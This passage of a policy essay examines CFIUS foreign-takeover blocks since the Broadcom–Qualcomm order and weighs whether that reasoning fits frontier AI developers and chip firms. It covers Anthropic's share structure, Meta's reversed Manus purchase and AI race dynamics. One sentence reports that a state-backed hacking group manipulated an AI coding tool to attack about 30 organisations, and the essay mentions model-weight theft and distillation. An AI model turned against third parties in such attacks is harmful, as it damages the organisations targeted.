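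The newest proposed rule covers American investment abroad. The U.S. Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026) would require Americans to report some investments in foreign companies working on sensitive technologies and would ban others. The law firm Wiley, in *Treasury's Proposed Outbound Investment Rule Adds Biotech and AI Prohibitions* (2026), dates the proposal to 22 October 2026 and explains that it would implement the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act. The Treasury is taking comments until 7 December. The proposal shares the 2018 order's aim of keeping the United States ahead in technology, but it would not help the government stop a foreign takeover of an American firm.

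### What later presidents blocked

Presidents issued at least six more prohibitions under Section 721 between the Broadcom order and December 2026. The table separates cases where the government feared the buyer might obtain something, such as data or know-how, from cases where it feared damage to the American firm's capacity to produce or invent.

| Date | Buyer and American business | Main public concern | Where the harm lay |
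|---|---|---|---|
| March 2018 | Broadcom and Qualcomm | Less research and a weaker position in 5G | The firm's capacity |
| March 2020 | Beijing Shiji and StayNTouch, a hotel software company | Access to hotel guests' data | What the buyer might obtain |
| August 2020 | ByteDance and Musical.ly, a video app that became part of TikTok | Access to users' data | What the buyer might obtain |
| May 2024 | MineOne, a Chinese-owned cryptocurrency firm, and land near a Wyoming missile base | Surveillance of the base | What the buyer might obtain |
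| January 2025 | Nippon Steel and U.S. Steel | Lower American steel production | The firm's capacity |
| July 2025 | Suirui and Jupiter Systems | Access to source code and customer information | What the buyer might obtain |
| January 2026 | HieFo and Emcore's chip business | Access to know-how and diversion of chips | Mainly what the buyer might obtain |

Of the six orders, only the Nippon Steel order clearly follows the Broadcom pattern, and it is the only one in which the buyer had no Chinese owner or controller. When a buyer is Chinese, the government can cite the risk of spying or technology transfer, so it has little need for a longer argument about research budgets. Two cases, Broadcom and Nippon Steel, are too few to prove a rule, but they suggest that officials argue about capacity when the buyer's nationality does not raise enough suspicion by itself.

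The published orders are also an incomplete record. Companies withdrew 390 notices from CFIUS between 2018 and 2024. Many filed again, but others abandoned their deals, and CFIUS keeps its reasons confidential. Some purchases may have ended because of arguments like Mir's, without a presidential order.

#### HieFo and Emcore

The HieFo case concerns chips, as the Broadcom case did, but the government's reasoning was more traditional. Emcore, a New Jersey company, made chips from indium phosphide, a semiconductor used in optical communications. In 2024 it sold its digital chip business and wafer-making operations for about $3 million to HieFo, a company founded by a former Emcore vice president, Genzao Zhang. Nobody notified CFIUS, whose staff found the deal later. According to Arnold & Porter's *EO Requires HieFo Divestment of Emcore Digital Chips Business* (2026), the staff were concerned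 about access to Emcore's intellectual property and expertise, and about the possible diversion of its chips "away from the United States".

On 2 January 2026, Trump gave HieFo 180 days to sell what it had bought (Debevoise & Plimpton, *President Trump Orders Chinese Acquirer to Divest U.S. Chips Business*, 2026). Cleary Gottlieb's *President Trump Issues Order Requiring HieFo Corporation to Divest Ownership* (2026) links this order and the Jupiter order to the America First Investment Policy and its aim of limiting Chinese access to advanced technology.

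The fear of diversion is partly a fear of losing supply, so the case falls partly on each side of the test. But the harm would have come from a buyer taking chips and knowledge elsewhere. In Mir's account of Broadcom, by contrast, the harm would have occurred even if Qualcomm's technology had stayed in San Diego, because there would have been less new technology each year.

#### Jupiter Systems

The Jupiter order also belongs to the older kind. Debevoise & Plimpton's *President Trump Uses CFIUS to Unwind 2020 Chinese Acquisition of Jupiter Systems* (2025) identifies the risk as unauthorised access to source code, technical data and customer information. But the order's aftermath shows how an order can damage the capacity of the firm it is supposed to protect. The Wire China's *Jupiter Systems, Part II* (2026) reported in August that Jupiter had recently had less than $1 million in the bank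 and was close to bankruptcy, and that its only rescue offer came from Suirui. If Jupiter fails, the American military will lose a supplier it has relied on for more than two decades. Qualcomm faced no such danger in 2018, because it was large and profitable and Trump stopped the takeover before it happened.

#### Nippon Steel and U.S. Steel

Nippon Steel, of Japan, agreed in December 2023 to buy U.S. Steel for $14.9 billion including debt. In a letter that leaked in September 2024, CFIUS warned that Nippon's business decisions could reduce American steel production, and that U.S. Steel might become less willing to seek tariffs against foreign competitors. Japan is a close American ally, and few people argued that Nippon would steal steelmaking secrets, since its technology was generally more advanced. As in Mir's letter, the harm would come from a foreign owner's commercial choices rather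 than a transfer of secrets.

CFIUS could not agree on a recommendation, and Biden blocked Nippon's purchase of U.S. Steel on 3 January 2025. It is hard to know how much the security argument influenced him. He had said in March 2024 that U.S. Steel should remain American-owned, before CFIUS had finished its review and during an election campaign in which both parties wanted steelworkers' votes. Both companies sued, alleging that politics had corrupted the review.

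Trump ordered a new review in April 2025 and on 13 June allowed the purchase after all, on condition that the companies signed a national security agreement with the government. Nippon promised to invest about $11 billion by 2028. The government received a "golden share", which lets it veto decisions such as moving production abroad or closing certain plants. The deal closed on 18 June.

This second decision matters more than Biden's block for judging the Broadcom order. The 2018 order secured no investment from Qualcomm, whereas in 2025 Trump allowed the acquisition and obtained commitments about what the government feared losing. A similar agreement with Broadcom could have set a minimum research budget for several years and protected the teams working on 5G standards.

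A promise to spend a set sum on research would have been harder to enforce, because inspectors can see whether a steel mill is running, but a company can spend the promised sum and still assign its best engineers to something else. Broadcom's debts would also have made such a promise harder to keep in any bad year. These are good reasons to doubt that conditions would have worked as well for Qualcomm, but they do not show that conditions were impossible. The government never publicly explained why it rejected them.

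### The same argument in an antitrust case

The government also used the argument to help Qualcomm in a case with no foreign buyer. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had sued Qualcomm in January 2017 over its patent licensing and chip sales. In May 2019 Lucy Koh, a federal judge in California, ruled that Qualcomm had broken antitrust law. She ordered it to license its patents to rival chipmakers and to renegotiate licences with its customers without threatening to cut off their chip supply.

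Qualcomm appealed and asked for a stay, which suspends a ruling while the appeal is heard. In July 2019 the Justice Department opposed the FTC and supported Qualcomm's request, submitting statements from the Defense and Energy Departments. Ellen Lord, a senior Defense Department official, told the court that limiting Qualcomm's ability to invest in research could harm national security and put American leadership in 5G at risk. Mir had made essentially the same argument about Broadcom's bid.

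The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, suspended the main parts of the order in August 2019, noting that the government itself was divided about the order's effect on the public interest. In August 2020, three of its judges unanimously reversed Koh's ruling, but on antitrust grounds. They held that Qualcomm had no antitrust duty to license rival chipmakers, and that its royalties and its policy of selling chips only to licensed customers did not unlawfully harm competition in the relevant chip markets. They also held that its past agreements with Apple had not shut out enough competition to justify the order. The FTC decided in March 2021 not to take the case to the Supreme Court.

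The security argument may therefore have helped Qualcomm gain time, but it did not decide the case. The judgment is not a legal precedent for protecting a company on the grounds that it leads in an important technology. The ruling also contradicted Broadcom's 2018 accusation that Qualcomm's licensing practices were anticompetitive, and so left Qualcomm's licensing income in place.

### The limit to foreign buyers

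The government could not have used Section 721 against Koh's order, and it cannot use it against an American buyer. According to the Congressional Research Service, CFIUS can review a takeover only if it is "by or with any foreign person" and could lead to foreign control. FIRRMA extended review to some property deals and some investments that do not give control, but these too must involve a foreign person.

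A company registered in the US can still count as foreign under the law. Keeler (2026) explains in *President Trump Orders HieFo Corporation to Divest EMCORE Corporation Chip and Wafer* that HieFo, a Delaware company, is a foreign person because a Chinese citizen controls it. The same test of control would have applied to Broadcom after its move to Delaware.

Broadcom's later purchases show that the President's power under Section 721 does not cover deals between American companies. In July 2018, three months after it became an American company, Broadcom agreed to buy the American software firm CA Technologies for $18.9 billion. CFIUS had no role because neither company was foreign. The same was true when Broadcom bought VMware in 2023. An American buyer could therefore make the research cuts that Mir feared, as Freshfields pointed out in 2018, and the President could not use Section 721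 to stop it.

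## How far does the case apply to frontier AI and AI chip firms?

People who argue about AI companies seldom cite the Broadcom order. The closest comments come from lawyers who wrote in 2018 about technology firms in general. The law firm Hughes Hubbard suggested that American technology companies could use the lessons of the case "to fend off hostile takeovers by foreign firms". Another law firm, Goodwin (2018), reported speculation that CFIUS was serving the administration's "America-first" economic aims. Comparing Qualcomm with a frontier AI developer, meaning a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models, is therefore reasoning by analogy, and there is no settled view on the comparison.

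### The 2018 argument applied to an AI developer

Mir feared that a foreign owner would load Qualcomm with debt and cut its research. Foreign investors in frontier AI have instead mostly bought minority stakes, which give the developers more money to spend. MGX, a technology fund backed by Abu Dhabi, has invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Qatar's sovereign wealth fund has invested in Anthropic and xAI. Humain, a Saudi state-owned AI company, announced a $3 billion investment in xAI in early 2026, which became a stake in SpaceX when Elon Musk merged the two companies.

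Anthropic turned down Saudi money in 2024 on national security grounds, according to CNBC. A year later its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told staff in a memo published by Wired that staying at the frontier would be much harder without Gulf capital. If Amodei was right, blocking Gulf investors could reduce research spending, which is what Mir wanted to prevent.

A buyer that took full control and cut costs would be more dangerous to an AI developer than to Qualcomm. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a reading of the company's prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026) puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion and expects the company to need more. A new owner could not easily escape those contracts but could decline to sign the next ones, and a developer without enough computing power cannot train a competitive model, however good its researchers are.

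Heavy debt can also arrive without a takeover. In Anthropic's case the prospective lender is Broadcom. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, describes financing that Anthropic can use to pay rent on its chips. If it borrowed the full amount, the first year's interest would be:

$42 billion × 0.09 = $3.78 billion

That is close to the $4.24 billion a year that Broadcom might have owed on its Qualcomm loans at 4 per cent. The interest compounds instead of falling due in cash, so the burden would come later. Mowshowitz calculates that Anthropic already had $131 billion on hand in October. Zinner (2026) reports in *Anthropic After the IPO* that Broadcom also bought about $1 billion of Anthropic's stock on 20 November. Broadcom has been an American company since 2018, so CFIUS has no authority over either arrangement.

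The next step in Mir's argument was the loss of influence over 5G standards, where the analogy is weak. AI has no close equivalent of a standard-essential patent, because a developer can train a model without following any common standard. AI's shared protocols, such as Anthropic's Model Context Protocol for connecting models to other software, are free to use. CUDA, the software programmers use to run AI work on Nvidia's chips, does more to keep customers from switching, but it protects Nvidia rather than model developers.

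Without such patents, an AI developer can lose its lead quickly. Mowshowitz describes the third quarter of 2026 as a rough patch for Anthropic, when its models lost ground in practical quality and it struggled against OpenAI and others. Its revenue still grew by 45 per cent in three months. A developer that stopped investing might therefore fall behind within months, whereas Qualcomm could have collected royalties on old inventions for years.

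Qualcomm's main rivals in 5G were all foreign, which made it easier to treat its lead as the country's lead. If an American AI developer falls behind, the firm that overtakes it may well be American too. For China to gain from Anthropic's decline, a Chinese developer would also have to get ahead of OpenAI and Google. The argument from Qualcomm would be stronger if one American company were far ahead of all the others, or if a single buyer could weaken several of them.

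China can also gain in ways that do not depend on who owns the company. *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026) summarises the prospectus's warnings about two of them. One is theft of model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who copies them can run the model, given enough chips. The other is distillation, in which a competitor puts many questions to a model and trains a cheaper one on the answers. American ownership prevents neither, though a foreign owner with access to the weights could make theft easier. That is the usual concern about technology transfer, and the government can act on it without any argument about research budgets.

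Access to chips probably matters more than ownership too. Bradford, Li and Waxman, in *How Domestic Institutions Shape the Global Tech War*, treat export controls, subsidies and limits on foreign investment as the main tools in the contest over advanced semiconductors, and expect the United States to keep favouring export controls over large-scale industrial policy. But they also note that the Chinese developer DeepSeek said in early 2025 it had matched ChatGPT's results with about 2,000 of Nvidia's lower-performance chips, while ChatGPT reportedly needed 10,000 advanced ones. Efficient methods can therefore make up for some of the difference in spending, though DeepSeek was catching up with an existing model, which is easier than building the first.

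The government can also restrict the models themselves. According to Zhou, the Commerce Department imposed worldwide export restrictions on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, in June 2026. Anthropic suspended all customers' access and restored it after the department lifted the restrictions. Unlike Section 721, this power applies directly to American-owned companies.

The argument's last step, from a Chinese lead to harm, is stronger for AI than it was for 5G patents. Zhou recounts Anthropic's statement that a hacking group supported by the Chinese state manipulated Anthropic's coding tool in September 2025 to attack about 30 organisations, and succeeded in a few cases. If Anthropic's own attribution is correct, a capable model can be used to do direct damage, whereas a patent mainly earns royalties. But the attackers used an American company's model, so American ownership did not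 prevent them from using it.

### What happened to the chip firms

Chip designers resemble Qualcomm more closely. They take years to develop a product, and a customer that has written software for one chip cannot easily switch to another. Yet the government has not acted on a single rationale in this industry either.

In November 2023 Bloomberg reported that the Biden administration had forced Prosperity7, the venture fund of the Saudi oil company Aramco, to sell its stake in Rain AI. Rain was a small Californian company designing chips that imitate the brain, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was an early investor. Prosperity7 had led a $25 million funding round in 2022 and sold its shares to an American venture firm after the CFIUS review. The government never published its reasons. Access to the technology is a more likely concern than research cuts, since Prosperity7 was funding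 research. In 2025 the technology press reported that Rain was looking for a buyer after a larger funding round fell through. No public evidence connects that failure to the forced sale, but a young company has fewer investors to replace one it loses than Qualcomm had.

The government allowed a much larger purchase by SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, which agreed in March 2025 to buy Ampere, an American designer of data-centre processors, for $6.5 billion. The deal closed that November. SoftBank borrows heavily, which is one of Mir's warning signs. But Ampere was losing money and did not lead its field, and SoftBank, which also controls the British chip designer Arm, had a commercial reason to keep developing Ampere's products. The government evidently did not think that having an indebted foreign buyer was enough to justify blocking the deal.

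In August 2025 the US government agreed to take a stake of about 10 per cent in Intel for $8.9 billion, paid for with grants that Intel had been awarded but not yet received. The government took no board seat and agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters. It also received a warrant to buy a further 5 per cent at a fixed price, which it can use only if Intel's share of its chip-manufacturing business falls below 51 per cent. The warrant gives Intel's other shareholders a reason to oppose selling the factories to any buyer, American or foreign.

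The Intel stake therefore guards against a danger that CFIUS cannot address, but it does little to protect research. Intel was cutting about 15 per cent of its core workforce that summer, under American management, and the agreement did not stop the cuts.

### China's block on Meta's purchase of Manus

China has used a similar power against an American buyer. Meta acquired Manus, whose AI agent browses the web and writes reports, on 29 December 2025. Most accounts put the price at about $2 billion, although Telecompaper's *Manus to separate from Meta following China adjudication* gives $2.5 billion. The article adds that China's main economic planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, reportedly told Meta to reverse the purchase on security grounds.

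Manus had tried to leave China before the sale. ChinaTechNews' *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026) reports that the company behind it had offices in Beijing and Wuhan until mid-2025, when it rebranded Manus as a Singapore company and laid off staff in China. Beijing still treated the company as its concern. American officials had similarly continued to treat Broadcom as their concern despite its move out of Singapore.

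The unwinding took months because Meta already owned the company. Stan's *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal* (2026) reported that by June Meta had cut Manus off from its data systems and the founders were seeking $1 billion to buy the business back. By September the founders were running it independently again. China Money Network's *Manus Resumes Independent Operations After China Blocks Meta's $2 Billion Deal* (2026) describes its future ownership as unresolved, with the Chinese technology group Tencent under discussion as a possible largest shareholder.

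Both governments wanted to prevent a foreign takeover of a promising company, but for different reasons. Mir expected Qualcomm to shrink if Broadcom bought it. Meta had good reason to invest in Manus, but China risked losing the technology and the people who built it.

### Could anyone make a hostile bid for an AI developer?

In February 2025 a group led by Musk offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI, and OpenAI's board unanimously rejected it. Section 721 would have been a poor defence against the bid because Musk's companies are American. Since OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, its nonprofit foundation has held the power to appoint the board of the business, and an outsider cannot take that power by buying shares.

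Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026, in an offering that raised a record $81.3 billion according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). A stock market listing normally exposes a company to hostile bids, as it did Qualcomm. But Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed in October, sets out five classes of common stock that divide ownership from control:

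| Class | Holder | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| A | The public and other investors | One per share |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | None, except where the law requires |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors |
| F | A company formed by the seven founders | 50.1 per cent of the total on general matters |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters only |

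Broadcom tried to win control of Qualcomm's board through a shareholder vote, and the same plan would fail at Anthropic. A bidder that bought every Class A share would still have less than half of the general votes, and even with a majority of them it could not elect the directors chosen by the trust. Delaware law also requires the board to approve a merger before shareholders vote on it.

A high price would not persuade the trustees in the usual way either. Anthropic describes them as financially disinterested. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, explains that they manage the trust for a purpose, whereas most trustees serve beneficiaries who could profit from a sale.

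The founders could still agree to sell. Under the charter in force before the listing, the trust's special share could not become an ordinary one without the trust's consent, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). Mowshowitz reads the new arrangements as letting the founders overrule the trust if the employees join them. So the share structure protects Anthropic from a buyer its founders oppose, and a CFIUS review would matter mostly when they favoured a foreign buyer.

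A bidder that won control could still lose much of the company's value if researchers who would not work for a new owner left for a competitor. After OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, a staff revolt and pressure from investors brought him back within four days (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*).

According to Zhou, the prospectus presents foreign ownership mainly as a data problem. A Justice Department rule in force since April 2025 restricts Anthropic's sharing of certain data with investors, suppliers or employees who are in China or have some Chinese connections. The rule applies no matter how few shares an investor holds.

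AI chip companies are more exposed. Nvidia and AMD each have a single class of voting shares, and no founder or trust controls the vote, so a bidder could in principle use Broadcom's method. Nvidia's size makes such a bid unrealistic, but smaller listed chip designers lack that protection.

### Should governments shield these firms?

The best argument for shielding AI developers is that a lost lead may be harder to recover than it was in 5G. Mowshowitz takes Anthropic's core business plan to be "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI. Suppose two developers are three months apart and each makes one unit of progress a month. Each doubles its speed when it reaches a certain level of capability. The leader makes six more units of progress in the three months before the follower reaches that level. The gap in capability has then doubled from three units to six, though the follower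 is still three months behind. If progress keeps accelerating, the gap in capability keeps growing.

This is a good reason to care which country leads, but a weaker reason to protect any one company. If Anthropic slowed down under a new owner, OpenAI or Google could still get there first. A government worried about the national lead would have to show that the buyer threatened the lead itself and not only one company's place in it.

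Supporters can also say that a review costs little compared with the possible harm. In defending the Broadcom block, the Federalist Society pointed out that CFIUS may consider a deal's long-term effects. CFIUS therefore need not wait until the harm is imminent. Suppose blocking a sale costs $10 billion and losing the lead in AI would cost $1 trillion. The block is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of that loss by more than one percentage point.

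However, the same calculation can justify almost any prohibition, because officials can always imagine a larger loss. One percentage point is also more than it sounds when every step in the argument has to hold. A review costs far less than a ban. The Heritage Foundation's *The CFIUS Must Review Any Broadcom–Qualcomm Deal* supported a review in 2018 but recommended doing it quickly, so that the United States would remain a leading destination for foreign investment.

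Critics worry that established companies will use national security to protect themselves from takeovers and competition law. Qualcomm brought CFIUS into the fight itself, which Broadcom called a "blatant, desperate act" in a remark quoted by Sheppard Mullin, and the Justice Department later cited Qualcomm's importance to 5G in opposing an antitrust ruling against the company. An AI company could make the same argument more forcefully, since officials already describe AI as a contest with China. Defenders reply that a risk can be real even if the company raising it has a selfish motive, and that CFIUS can investigate it independently. This reply is stronger for takeovers than for antitrust. Anthropic's founders hardly need CFIUS to stay in charge, but a dominant AI company might benefit greatly if regulators were reluctant to weaken a "national champion".

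Shielding firms could also make capital scarcer, which matters in an industry that spends so much on computing power. Anthropic's record offering suggests that the largest developers can now raise enormous sums without selling control, an option Rain did not have. Strict screening would probably hurt mainly small chip companies, which could otherwise come to compete with the firms the government is trying to keep strong.

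Other governments may copy the practice, and American companies will then lose acquisitions, as Meta lost Manus. China probably did not learn this from the Broadcom order, since it had its own security concerns and had already stopped Qualcomm from buying NXP in 2018. But it is harder for Washington to object to the Manus decision when it has claimed the same right to disregard a company's new legal home.

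The most serious objection is that talk of a race makes the race worse. If each government treats the other's progress as a threat, each has a reason to push its developers to move faster and to excuse them from precautions. According to Zhou, Anthropic already warns in its prospectus that stricter rules in Western countries could help competitors elsewhere. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic as unwilling to slow down unless the rest of the industry does too.

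Those who favour shielding can answer that the rivalry exists whether or not CFIUS reviews a takeover, and that refusing one buyer does not require anybody to train models faster. Bradford and her co-authors also find that domestic politics and commercial interests restrain all sides in the contest over chips. That may be right, but a technological-leadership argument weakens those restraints, because officials who accept it learn to count any slowdown by an American company as a gain for China. By that reasoning, a developer that paused a dangerous model for safety testing would look much like Qualcomm under an owner that cut its research.
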